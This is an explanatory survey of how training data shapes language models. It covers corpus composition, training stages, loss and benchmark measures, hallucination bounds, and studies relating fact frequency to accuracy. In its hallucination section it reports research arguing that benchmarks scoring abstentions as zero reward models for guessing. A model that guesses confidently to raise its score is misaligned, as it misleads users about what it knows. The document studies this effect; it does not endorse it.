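# How training data shapes language models: evidence from general, code, scientific, biomedical and legal corpora

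## Training corpora and the kinds of evidence about their effects

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It learns to do this from a corpus, the collection of text its developers train it on. Large corpora now run to trillions of words and combine web pages with program code, scientific papers, reference works and text generated by other models. Models with the same design but different corpora can differ in their knowledge, errors and behaviour. Researchers therefore try to trace abilities and errors back to the training text. Some also hope to predict a model's behaviour from a data audit, an inspection of its corpus.

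### Tokens and next-token prediction

Language models read text as tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed list, keeping most common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports 3.7 billion tokens and 3.16 billion words for Wikipedia and Wikibooks, or about 1.2 tokens per word. The ratio varies with the text and the tokenizer. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained a separate tokenizer for each of two corpora. They counted 1.42 tokens per word for the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and 1.95 for a mixture rich in dialogue and speech to children, partly because the mixture's many short documents need more boundary markers. Two corpora with the same number of words can therefore differ by more than a third in tokens, so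 any comparison of equal-sized corpora has to state whether size is measured in words or tokens.

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a document. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. The procedure does not mark whether statements are true, current or well argued.

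### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a broad corpus. Corpus sizes vary widely. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a corpus of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it from the web. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens for a much larger model and acknowledges that its list of sources is incomplete. Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has a pretraining corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the models' training from beginning to end.

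Midtraining is a planned late part of pretraining in which the mixture shifts towards selected or specialised data. For Olmo 3 it used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, and the mixture was very different from that of earlier pretraining. Web pages made up 27.5% of it, code 20%, synthetic mathematics 19% and question-and-answer text 14%. The rest was worked reasoning, instructions with answers, and academic PDFs. More than half of the tokens came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. A further stage then trained the models to handle long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

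Continued pretraining also uses next-token prediction, but it starts from a finished model and specialises it with a domain corpus, such as court opinions or biomedical papers. The original model often comes from a different developer. *Notes on Midtraining* (Wolfe, 2026) cites trial runs of about 1 billion tokens and full runs of 50 billion or more. It also notes that the line between midtraining and continued pretraining is blurry and that authors use the two terms inconsistently. The distinction is useful for tracing the effects of training data because a team that midtrains its own model knows the whole corpus, whereas a team that adapts someone else's model may know only the data it added.

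Finetuning comes last and uses far less data, usually examples of a request with a good answer, to teach a task, a format or a way of answering. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers was finetuned on about 2.27 million such examples, 42% of them from mathematics and science and 30% from programming. Other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. Ai2 then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not finetuned; in comparisons, the term also refers to the model from which an adapted model was made.

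### What a corpus contains: the example of Olmo 3

The composition of a corpus, or its mixture, is the share of it that comes from each source, domain, language or date. Ettinger and colleagues publish both the pool of cleaned text available for pretraining Olmo 3 and the mixture they drew from it.

| Source | Content | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mixture | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
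| Common Crawl | Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| olmOCR science PDFs | Academic documents | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Stack-Edu | Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| FineMath 3+ | Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| arXiv | Papers with their LaTeX notation | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedic text | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
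| Total | | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Code makes up about 1.5% of Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* but almost 7% of the training mixture, because training went through the code about three times on average. The mathematical pages appear more than four times, while the mixture includes barely half of the available web text. Shares calculated from the pool therefore differ from the shares used in training, as Ai2 warns at the top of the pool's dataset card. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports its training data more clearly, with tables that list the raw tokens, the number of epochs (complete passes through the source), the resulting effective tokens and the share for each source and phase.

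Before any weighting, the Ai2 team cleaned the web text, starting from 252.6 billion documents collected between 2013 and the end of 2024. Filters removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, repetitive pages, and non-English pages. That left 38.7 billion documents, about 15%. The length filters alone removed 103 billion.

Deduplication followed in three steps. The first removed exact copies and cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents. The second removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and left 9.8 billion. The third removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, mostly menus and other boilerplate, which cut the remaining text by 14% but deleted few whole documents. Some developers do less. The two web collections in *OPEN-1B* were each deduplicated by their original publishers,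 but nobody removed the overlap between them, so some pages occur more often than the stated shares suggest.

Ettinger and colleagues then sorted the web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers of quality. "Quality" here means only the score from a small classifier trained to distinguish chatbot conversations, instruction data and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text. They discarded the lowest 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. They chose the shares of topics and sources by training many small models on different mixtures and comparing them.

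The table for this corpus has no row for medicine or law, which matters when judging a model by its data. Medical and legal text is in the web pages and PDFs, and estimating how much there is depends on the topic classifier, which agreed with the reference labels on about 76% of a 20,000-page test set. Code has a row, but web pages about software development also contain code, and the weighting raised the share of those pages. The web text runs to December 2024, but the copy of Wikipedia runs only to March 2023.

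### Two measures of effect

Held-out loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was absent from its training. Lower is better. For a text of N tokens the usual formula is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

with the sum running over every token in the text. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. If a three-token text received probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits per token. Since tokenizers differ, researchers who compare models often divide by the length of the text in bytes instead, which gives bits per byte.

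Researchers can compute loss for any kind of text, and it is sensitive to small changes in a corpus. But it is a poor measure of whether a model can do anything useful with what it has learned. For example, a model might lower its loss by better predicting the style and formatting of court opinions without getting more legal questions right.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model gets right. It is closer to what people want to know, but small models often score no better than chance, which is 25% on questions with four options, so their scores may not show a real difference between two corpora. Scores also vary between runs of the same test. Ettinger and colleagues tested each of 14 finished models three times and found a typical standard deviation of about 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, and about 1.5 points on GPQA,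 a smaller set of hard science questions. A one-point gain from new training data could therefore be meaningful on MMLU but could easily be noise on GPQA. Benchmark questions can also leak into the corpus, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

For experiments with small models, the Ai2 team combined the two measures by computing bits per byte on the correct answers to benchmark questions. This shows progress before the model can produce those answers.

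### Fixed-budget substitution

Experiments on composition usually hold the total number of training tokens constant, since more training tends to improve a model whatever the text. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the work behind the Olmo 3 mixture, states this formally. With a budget of R tokens, training takes pᵢ × R tokens from source i, and the shares p₁, p₂, …, pₘ add up to 1, so raising one share means lowering at least one other.

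In fixed-budget substitution, adding tokens from one source means removing tokens from others. Suppose a team with a budget of 1 trillion tokens raises the share of code from 10% to 25%. Code grows from 100 billion to 250 billion tokens, so the team must remove 150 billion tokens of other data. If all other sources shrink in proportion, each loses a sixth, and 600 billion tokens of web text become 500 billion. If the team removes only web text, 450 billion tokens of it remain. Both experiments test "25% code", but they may give different results because each measures the value of the added code minus the value of the data it replaced.

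The team could instead keep all the old data and add 150 billion tokens of code. The second model would then train on 15% more text than the first, so a gain may come from the extra training. If only 100 billion distinct tokens of code exist, a 25% share means going through them two and a half times, and repeated text is not equivalent to new text. Chen and colleagues' method caps the tokens drawn from a source at k times its size, with k set to 4 in their main experiments.

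Researchers face the same choice in an ablation, an experiment in which they retrain a model without one part of the data and compare the two models. If they remove 100 billion tokens of code, they must either shorten the training run or add other data, and the result depends on what they add.

### Kinds of evidence

Suppose a model answers questions about Paris well but questions about the Russian city of Perm badly. Researchers could investigate why in several ways, which support different conclusions. They could derive from the training objective that rare facts are harder to learn, count the documents that mention each city, retrain the model with more text about Perm, compare the model with a version adapted to Russian geography, or search for the training documents behind a particular wrong answer.

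| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why an effect should occur, and under what conditions | Simplifying assumptions that real models may not meet |
| Counting | Whether accuracy follows frequency, or co-occurrence (two names in the same document or passage), over many facts | Correlation only: frequent facts may also be easier for other reasons |
| Controlled retraining | That a change in the corpus caused a change in the model | High cost, hence mostly small models; fixed-budget substitution |
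| Comparison of adapted and base models | The net effect of a whole domain corpus on a model of practical size | Several things change together, such as content, format and amount of training |
| Attribution | Which training documents probably contributed to a given output | Approximate estimates that are hard to check on large models |

Controlled retraining supports the firmest causal claims, but its cost limits its use. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. Few groups could afford a second run to measure the effect of one part of the data. Researchers therefore use small models, or start from a model late in its training and vary only the data used after that point. The Ai2 team tested many candidate datasets by training an existing model further on 5 billion tokens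 of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, then comparing the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. This is cheaper, but it measures the effect of adding the data at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of including them from the start.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reduces the compute needed per experiment by running ten experiments inside a single training run of 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Together, the ten experiments changed only 1.8% of the data. The design assumes that the experiments do not affect one another, so Bordt and Pawelczyk also devised a test for interactions between them. The design suits small insertions, but it cannot be used to measure the effect of replacing web text with code in a quarter of the corpus.

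Even carefully matched training runs differ in some way. Vaira and colleagues used the same word budget, model designs and training procedure for both corpora, but the separate tokenizers produced different token counts, so they needed an additional control for the amount of training. They also repeated the main runs with only two random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Two seeds give at best a rough idea of how much two models would differ by chance.

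Researchers use attribution to try to estimate the effects of training data without retraining. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates how a model's output would change if one training example were missing. Removing the example and training again would measure this directly, and older attribution methods came close to this by training tens to thousands of models. For large models, researchers now approximate the answer from the trained model itself, which makes the method practical, but they can rarely check the estimate against the result of retraining.

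## Theory: what the training objective predicts

The training objective fixes what an ideal language model would do with its corpus: it would reproduce the corpus's statistics. To see why, write p(x | c) for how often token x follows context c in the corpus, and q(x | c) for the probability that the model gives to x in that context. The model's average loss over the corpus, known as the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

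cross-entropy = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the corpus, the loss that remains when the model's probabilities match the corpus exactly. It depends on the text alone, so training cannot reduce it. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss caused by any mismatch:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) × Σ p(x | c) × log₂ [p(x | c) / q(x | c)]

with the first sum running over contexts and the second over tokens. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p in every context that occurs. The lowest possible loss is therefore H(p), and only a model with the corpus's own conditional frequencies reaches it.

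Suppose 400 documents contain the same sentence about a battle, and 300 end it with the correct year and 100 with one particular wrong year. A model that gives the two years probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.81 bits. A model that gives the correct year 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 is more accurate but has a higher average loss, 1.67 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits on each of the 100 documents with the wrong year.

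*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) applies the same decomposition to word frequencies, as a rough measure of the distance between a corpus and a benchmark. It reports that models scored higher when their training corpus was closer to the benchmark. Word frequencies are a crude substitute for p(x | c), which is too sparse to estimate directly for long contexts.

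If p means the training documents themselves, the ideal model reproduces them and gives every new document a probability of zero, so its held-out loss is infinite. Developers want low held-out loss, so p is better read as the wider body of text from which the corpus was sampled. A model that matched this wider p exactly would add no errors of its own, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that training one would take a prohibitive amount of data.

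### Corpora as mixtures of sources

Corpora combine many sources, and the minimum also determines how an ideal model combines them. Let source s make up a share πₛ of the corpus. Let pₛ(c) be the frequency of context c in that source, and pₛ(x | c) the frequency with which x follows it there. Across the whole corpus, c followed by x has frequency Σ πₛ pₛ(c) pₛ(x | c). Dividing by the overall frequency of c gives the ideal prediction:

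p(x | c) = Σ wₛ(c) × pₛ(x | c), where wₛ(c) = πₛ pₛ(c) / Σ πᵣ pᵣ(c)

and the last sum runs over all sources r. By Bayes' rule, the weight wₛ(c) is the probability that the text comes from source s, given the context so far. The ideal prediction is thus an average of the sources' predictions, weighted by how probable each source is in that context.

If 2% of a corpus is medical text and a context is 500 times more likely in medical text than elsewhere, the medical source gets a weight of (0.02 × 500) / (0.02 × 500 + 0.98), or 0.91. If the next word is "placebo" with probability 0.3 in medical text and 0.01 elsewhere, its predicted probability is 0.91 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.01, or about 0.27. With a medical share of 0.2%, the weight falls to 0.50 and the predicted probability to 0.155. The table adds a context that is equally common everywhere and one that is almost exclusively medical, with the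 probabilities of "placebo" in each source held fixed.

| How much likelier the context is in medical text | Medical weight at a 2% share | Probability of "placebo" | Medical weight at a 0.2% share | Probability of "placebo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 500 times | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.155 |
| 50,000 times | 0.999 | 0.300 | 0.990 | 0.297 |

A source's share of the corpus acts as a prior, which context can override. In the last row, a tenfold cut in medical text changes the prediction by only 1%. Contexts that favor one source this strongly arise easily because the evidence from successive words multiplies. If six words are each three times as likely in medical text, given the words before them, the whole context is 729 times as likely there. The shares matter most when the context leaves the source in doubt, as a short or vaguely worded question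 does.

The formula holds however the corpus is divided, whether by website, date or quality, and the model needs no source labels. It implies that a question worded like a conspiracy forum post can get a different answer from one worded like an exam question, because the wording changes the weight given to each part of the corpus. Each part's share is measured in the text used for training, counting repeats, rather than in all the text available.

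However, the last row is a limited guide to a model's medical answers at a 0.2% share, because the calculation assumes that the model has learned medical text equally well at both shares. But a tenfold cut leaves only a tenth of the examples to learn from, and below some threshold the model may not start learning a rare domain at all.

### Facts that occur only once

Averaging over sources explains how a model can repeat errors in its corpus. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model can also be bound to produce errors that its corpus does not contain. The result concerns hallucinations (plausible but false statements) about arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule or pattern, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover sums and inequalities, because a model could learn the rules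 behind them.

The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from one unchanging source, with at most one such fact in each.
- Every statement in them is true.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

It also measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements to which it gives a certain probability occur, on average, with that probability in the source text.

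Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Fifty celebrities account for 800 of them, and another 200 people appear once each. The Good–Turing method estimates how much of the next sample will be new from the fraction of the current sample that occurs exactly once. That fraction is 200 out of 1,000, so about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people absent from the corpus. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to such new statements. It has no information about which of them are true, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of that probability goes to false birthdays.

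The 20% is a fraction of statements, not of people. In the example, 80% of the people appear only once. The predicted errors are about people missing from the corpus, not those who appear once, whose birthdays the model could memorise. The once-seen facts are used only to estimate how often those missing people come up.

Kalai and Vempala considered only text generated without a prompt. The 2025 preprint, and then Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to questions and to models that may answer "I don't know". They did so by relating generation to a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The rate of generated errors is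 then at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For arbitrary facts, the final bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the fraction of training examples whose question is answered exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. Its proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turns on one step: since the model's output cannot depend on a birthday it never saw, one may suppose that chance picks the date after training is over.

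With s = 0.20 and E = 364, the bound for 100 million birthday statements is 18% minus δ. For one million statements it is under 8% minus δ, because the third term subtracts almost 12 points. "At least 20%" is therefore a rule of thumb for very large samples. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. Its error rate stays close to s, so no general argument from calibration could prove a much higher rate.

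Pretraining should produce a calibrated base model because it minimizes cross-entropy. If the model gave a whole group of statements too much probability, scaling that probability down would reduce the cross-entropy, so the model would not yet be at a minimum. Tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, are consistent with this. Its answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this support is indirect, since the theorem concerns free generation.

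Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler quantity, the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. Under the same assumptions about sparse and unpredictable facts, a model that produces such statements will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone does not remove the errors if the model still produces unseen statements. However, "false" here means that the model's source could not contain the statement, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a statement that its Wikipedia source could not contain, even if the statement is true.

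Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose. Hallucination also increased with this share in small neural models finetuned on invented biographies. These results confirm the mechanism in clean data, but nobody has shown that counting once-seen facts in a web corpus is enough to determine a large model's error rate. Copied pages, multiple wordings of one fact and partly predictable facts all violate the assumptions.

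The bound does not fully explain why models invent references to books and articles. Authors, universities and indexes list most publications several times, so the share seen only once in training should be low. Yet invented references were among the best-known errors of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these errors need another explanation, such as limited model capacity.

### Finetuned models that can abstain

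The main objection to applying the bound to chatbots is that it depends on calibration, which finetuning can remove. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it does not violate the theorem because its δ is large. The 2025 preprint therefore claims that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

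Adding more "I don't know" answers to the pretraining corpus would not have this effect. The 2026 bound already allows for them. A calibrated base model learns how often people abstain on a given kind of question, rather than learning to abstain when it doesn't know the answer itself.

Later training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, or discourage it from doing so. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage abstaining because they score both a wrong answer and an abstention as zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They put 4,326 factual questions to GPT-5, a 2025 model, and scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. The average score was 0.05 when the questions did not mention the scoring rule and 0.18 when they did. The model and its training data were the same both times, so a count of rare facts in the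 corpus could not have predicted the difference.

### Where the theory stops

The loss decomposition describes the best possible model, which a real model may be unable to represent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that indicates which is correct came earlier. If both versions are equally common, the model errs at least half the time, however good the corpus. Tokenization imposes a similar limit. DeepSeek-V3, a large 2024 model, answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which it processes as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counted correctly. If the two had similar training data, as Kalai and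 colleagues assume, the corpus does not explain the error.

Training may also end far from the minimum. The mixture formula contains each source's share but not its place in the training order, so order should not matter for a model that reached the minimum, but in practice it does. Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of their finetuning examples ten times. In T5-Small, an early Google model, this cut hallucinations by roughly 40% when the repeats came last and made no difference to the final rate when they came first. In two versions of GPT-2, early repetition reduced hallucinations by 8–10% and late repetition increased them. Midtraining would also have little point if only the overall shares mattered.

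The training objective does not determine how a model handles contexts that never occur in the corpus. The divergence weights each context by its frequency p(c), so these contexts contribute nothing, and any prediction for them is compatible with the minimum loss. The model's predictions there depend on how it generalises. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training data and may mislead some models.

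Reinforcement learning changes the training objective. In the battle example, matching the corpus means giving the wrong year a probability of 0.25. If training instead rewards only the correct year, the best policy is to give that year every time, even though the corpus has not changed.

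## Counting studies: whether accuracy follows frequency in the corpus

If a language model reproduces the statistics of its corpus, it should do better on facts and phrases that are common there. Researchers can test this without retraining the model. They count how often a term, a pair of names or a phrase occurs in the corpus, sort test questions by that count, and check whether accuracy rises with it. Researchers also use this method in medicine, where they count mentions of diseases and demographic groups, and in law, where they use the prominence of a court or case as a proxy for frequency.

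### Searching a corpus

Scanning trillions of tokens for every question would take too long, so researchers first build an index. *What's In My Big Data?*, a set of tools from Ai2 and its collaborators, can count things across a whole corpus, such as its most common phrases, and find the documents that contain a given string.

Infini-gram, a search engine from the University of Washington and Ai2, counts phrases of any length using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "born in Florence" are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. Each look-up halves the remaining range, so finding each end takes only about 40 look-ups in a trillion-token corpus.

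Exact search treats "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" as different strings and doesn't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Entity linking addresses both problems by matching each mention to a database entry, but it is slow. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to link 2.1 terabytes of text.

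### Number frequency and arithmetic

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted the numbers in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte English corpus. They then tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI had trained on it. The model had to multiply about 100 different numbers by each number from 1 to 50. For each task they calculated a performance gap:

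gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was common in the corpus than when it was rare. Grouping the problems by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer widened this gap to 89.9 points. On addition problems, the model was right 88.2% of the time, and the gap by first number was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times, so unfamiliarity with the numbers themselves does not explain the gaps.

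The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers disappeared when the task was converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. With eight examples, the model was right 99.6% of the time for both groups. Frequency may therefore matter less once a model has learned a rule that works.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and caution is warranted because a tenth of 100 numbers is only ten, and common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Still, accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, which are about equally large.

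*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. It repeated the analysis during training, counting only the text each model had seen so far. Accuracy followed frequency in the larger models, and further training improved accuracy more on common cases than on rare ones.

### Facts and the documents that mention them

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the same holds for facts. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They tested several model families on one set of trivia questions and one set of search questions, with four example questions in each prompt. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the trivia questions correctly when the corpus held about 10 such documents and more than 55%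 when it held about 10,000.

The number of documents containing both of a question's names is only a rough measure of how often a corpus states a fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents with both names was still a better measure than counting mentions of one name. Among questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, counts of either name alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

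Counts from five corpora ranked the questions in much the same order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Counts from a public corpus can therefore partly stand in for counts from a private one. The similarity also suggests that adding another general web collection would help little with rare facts.

Larger models did better throughout. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to become competitive, but this estimate extrapolates very far from one model family and doesn't account for better data or longer training. Even so, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare knowledge despite the gains from scale.

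### Likely and unlikely answers

Frequency can also affect tasks that require no factual knowledge. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued from the training objective that models should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if the task has only one right answer. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Their results for GPT-4 include:

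| Task | What varies | Accuracy in the common or likely case | Accuracy in the rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Frequency of the variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |

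GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English with a similar structure, as one would expect if the model produced the kind of text people usually write when it could not reliably decode the letters.

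Shift ciphers can separate difficulty from frequency, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains. A shift of 13 takes more steps than a shift of 12, but it is over 100 times more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. If a model does better with 13, it isn't because the task is easier. These frequencies describe Internet text in general, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's corpus.

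Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, reduced this effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first such model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens on unlikely answers, so these seem to have been harder for it even when it got them right. The model is now two years old, so these percentages don't show how well current models decode ciphers.

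### Comparing whole corpora with benchmarks

All these studies count specific terms or phrases. Kim and colleagues, whose "lexical imprint" is the trace that a corpus's word frequencies leave on a model, compare a whole corpus with a whole benchmark. Let Q(w) be the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) the share in the corpus. Their measure is the cross-entropy

−Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

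with the sum running over the benchmark's vocabulary. A lower value means a closer match. A word that makes up 1% of the benchmark and 0.1% of the corpus adds 0.01 × log₂ 1,000, or about 0.1 bits. If its share of the corpus doubles, its contribution falls by 0.01 bits.

The researchers trained models of three sizes, up to 3.36 billion parameters, on samples from four web corpora. On all ten benchmarks, accuracy was higher when the training data matched the benchmark more closely. Almost every benchmark word occurred in every corpus, so the corpora differed in how often those words occurred.

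The four corpora also differ in style and quality, so Kim and colleagues varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked its documents by their effect on the cross-entropy with seven target benchmarks, kept between 20% and 80% of them, and trained each new model on 70 billion tokens. In the DCLM corpus, accuracy on the targets rose with every cut, by about 14 points per bit of cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. After the team removed documents that shared 13-word sequences with the benchmarks, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained, so leaked test questions explain only a small part of the improvement.

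A benchmark score thus depends partly on how well the test's vocabulary matches the corpus's. But the measure ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It failed to rank corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

### Comparing published models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, looked for similar patterns across 92 open models from 2019 to 2024. They recorded each model's size, number of training tokens, design and data composition, then fitted a statistical model to predict benchmark scores. Adding design and composition to size and token count reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. For HumanEval, a programming test, the error fell from 8.1 to 6.9 points. Composition clearly helps predict scores beyond what size can, although some of the improvement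 comes from design features.

The share of code in the training data was among the most useful predictors. Models trained on a larger share of code did better on HumanEval but worse on several tests of ordinary language, and 15–25% code appeared to be the best compromise.

Models with a higher estimated share of web text in their training data tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many developers do not publish their data shares, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model with no prompt and classifying them. Where the true web share was known, the estimates correlated with it at 0.92. The finding therefore applies to models that generate more web-like text, which were usually but not always trained on more web text.

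The team checked both patterns by training small models (460 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens each. The code results largely agreed with the predictions. The web results were mixed. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the web share rose, but by a loss-based measure the model with 50% web text did slightly better than the one with 30%. Because the token budget was fixed, adding web text meant removing other text, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated in this comparison.

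### Whether frequent facts are simply easier

The main objection to counting studies is that frequent facts may be easier for models to get right for reasons other than frequency. Many documents state that Paris is the capital of France, but a model can also work this out from texts about French presidents, embassies and the Eiffel Tower. Questions about famous things may also be more clearly worded.

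Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions with few relevant documents in the corpus are inherently harder by measuring how well people answered them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The comparison is imperfect because the people could read the relevant Wikipedia text, while the models had to answer from memory.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had few. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain the drop. But the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly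 worse overall.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, avoided that problem by replacing documents instead of deleting them. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose developers published the training data in order along with saved copies of the model. They picked facts that a model had just learned, which it answered wrongly at one saved copy and correctly at every later one. They went back to the earlier copy, swapped documents that mentioned both names for unrelated ones, and repeated that stretch of training five times. Accuracy on these facts fell, while other facts were hardly affected. When they instead moved matching documents earlier in training, models learned some facts sooner.

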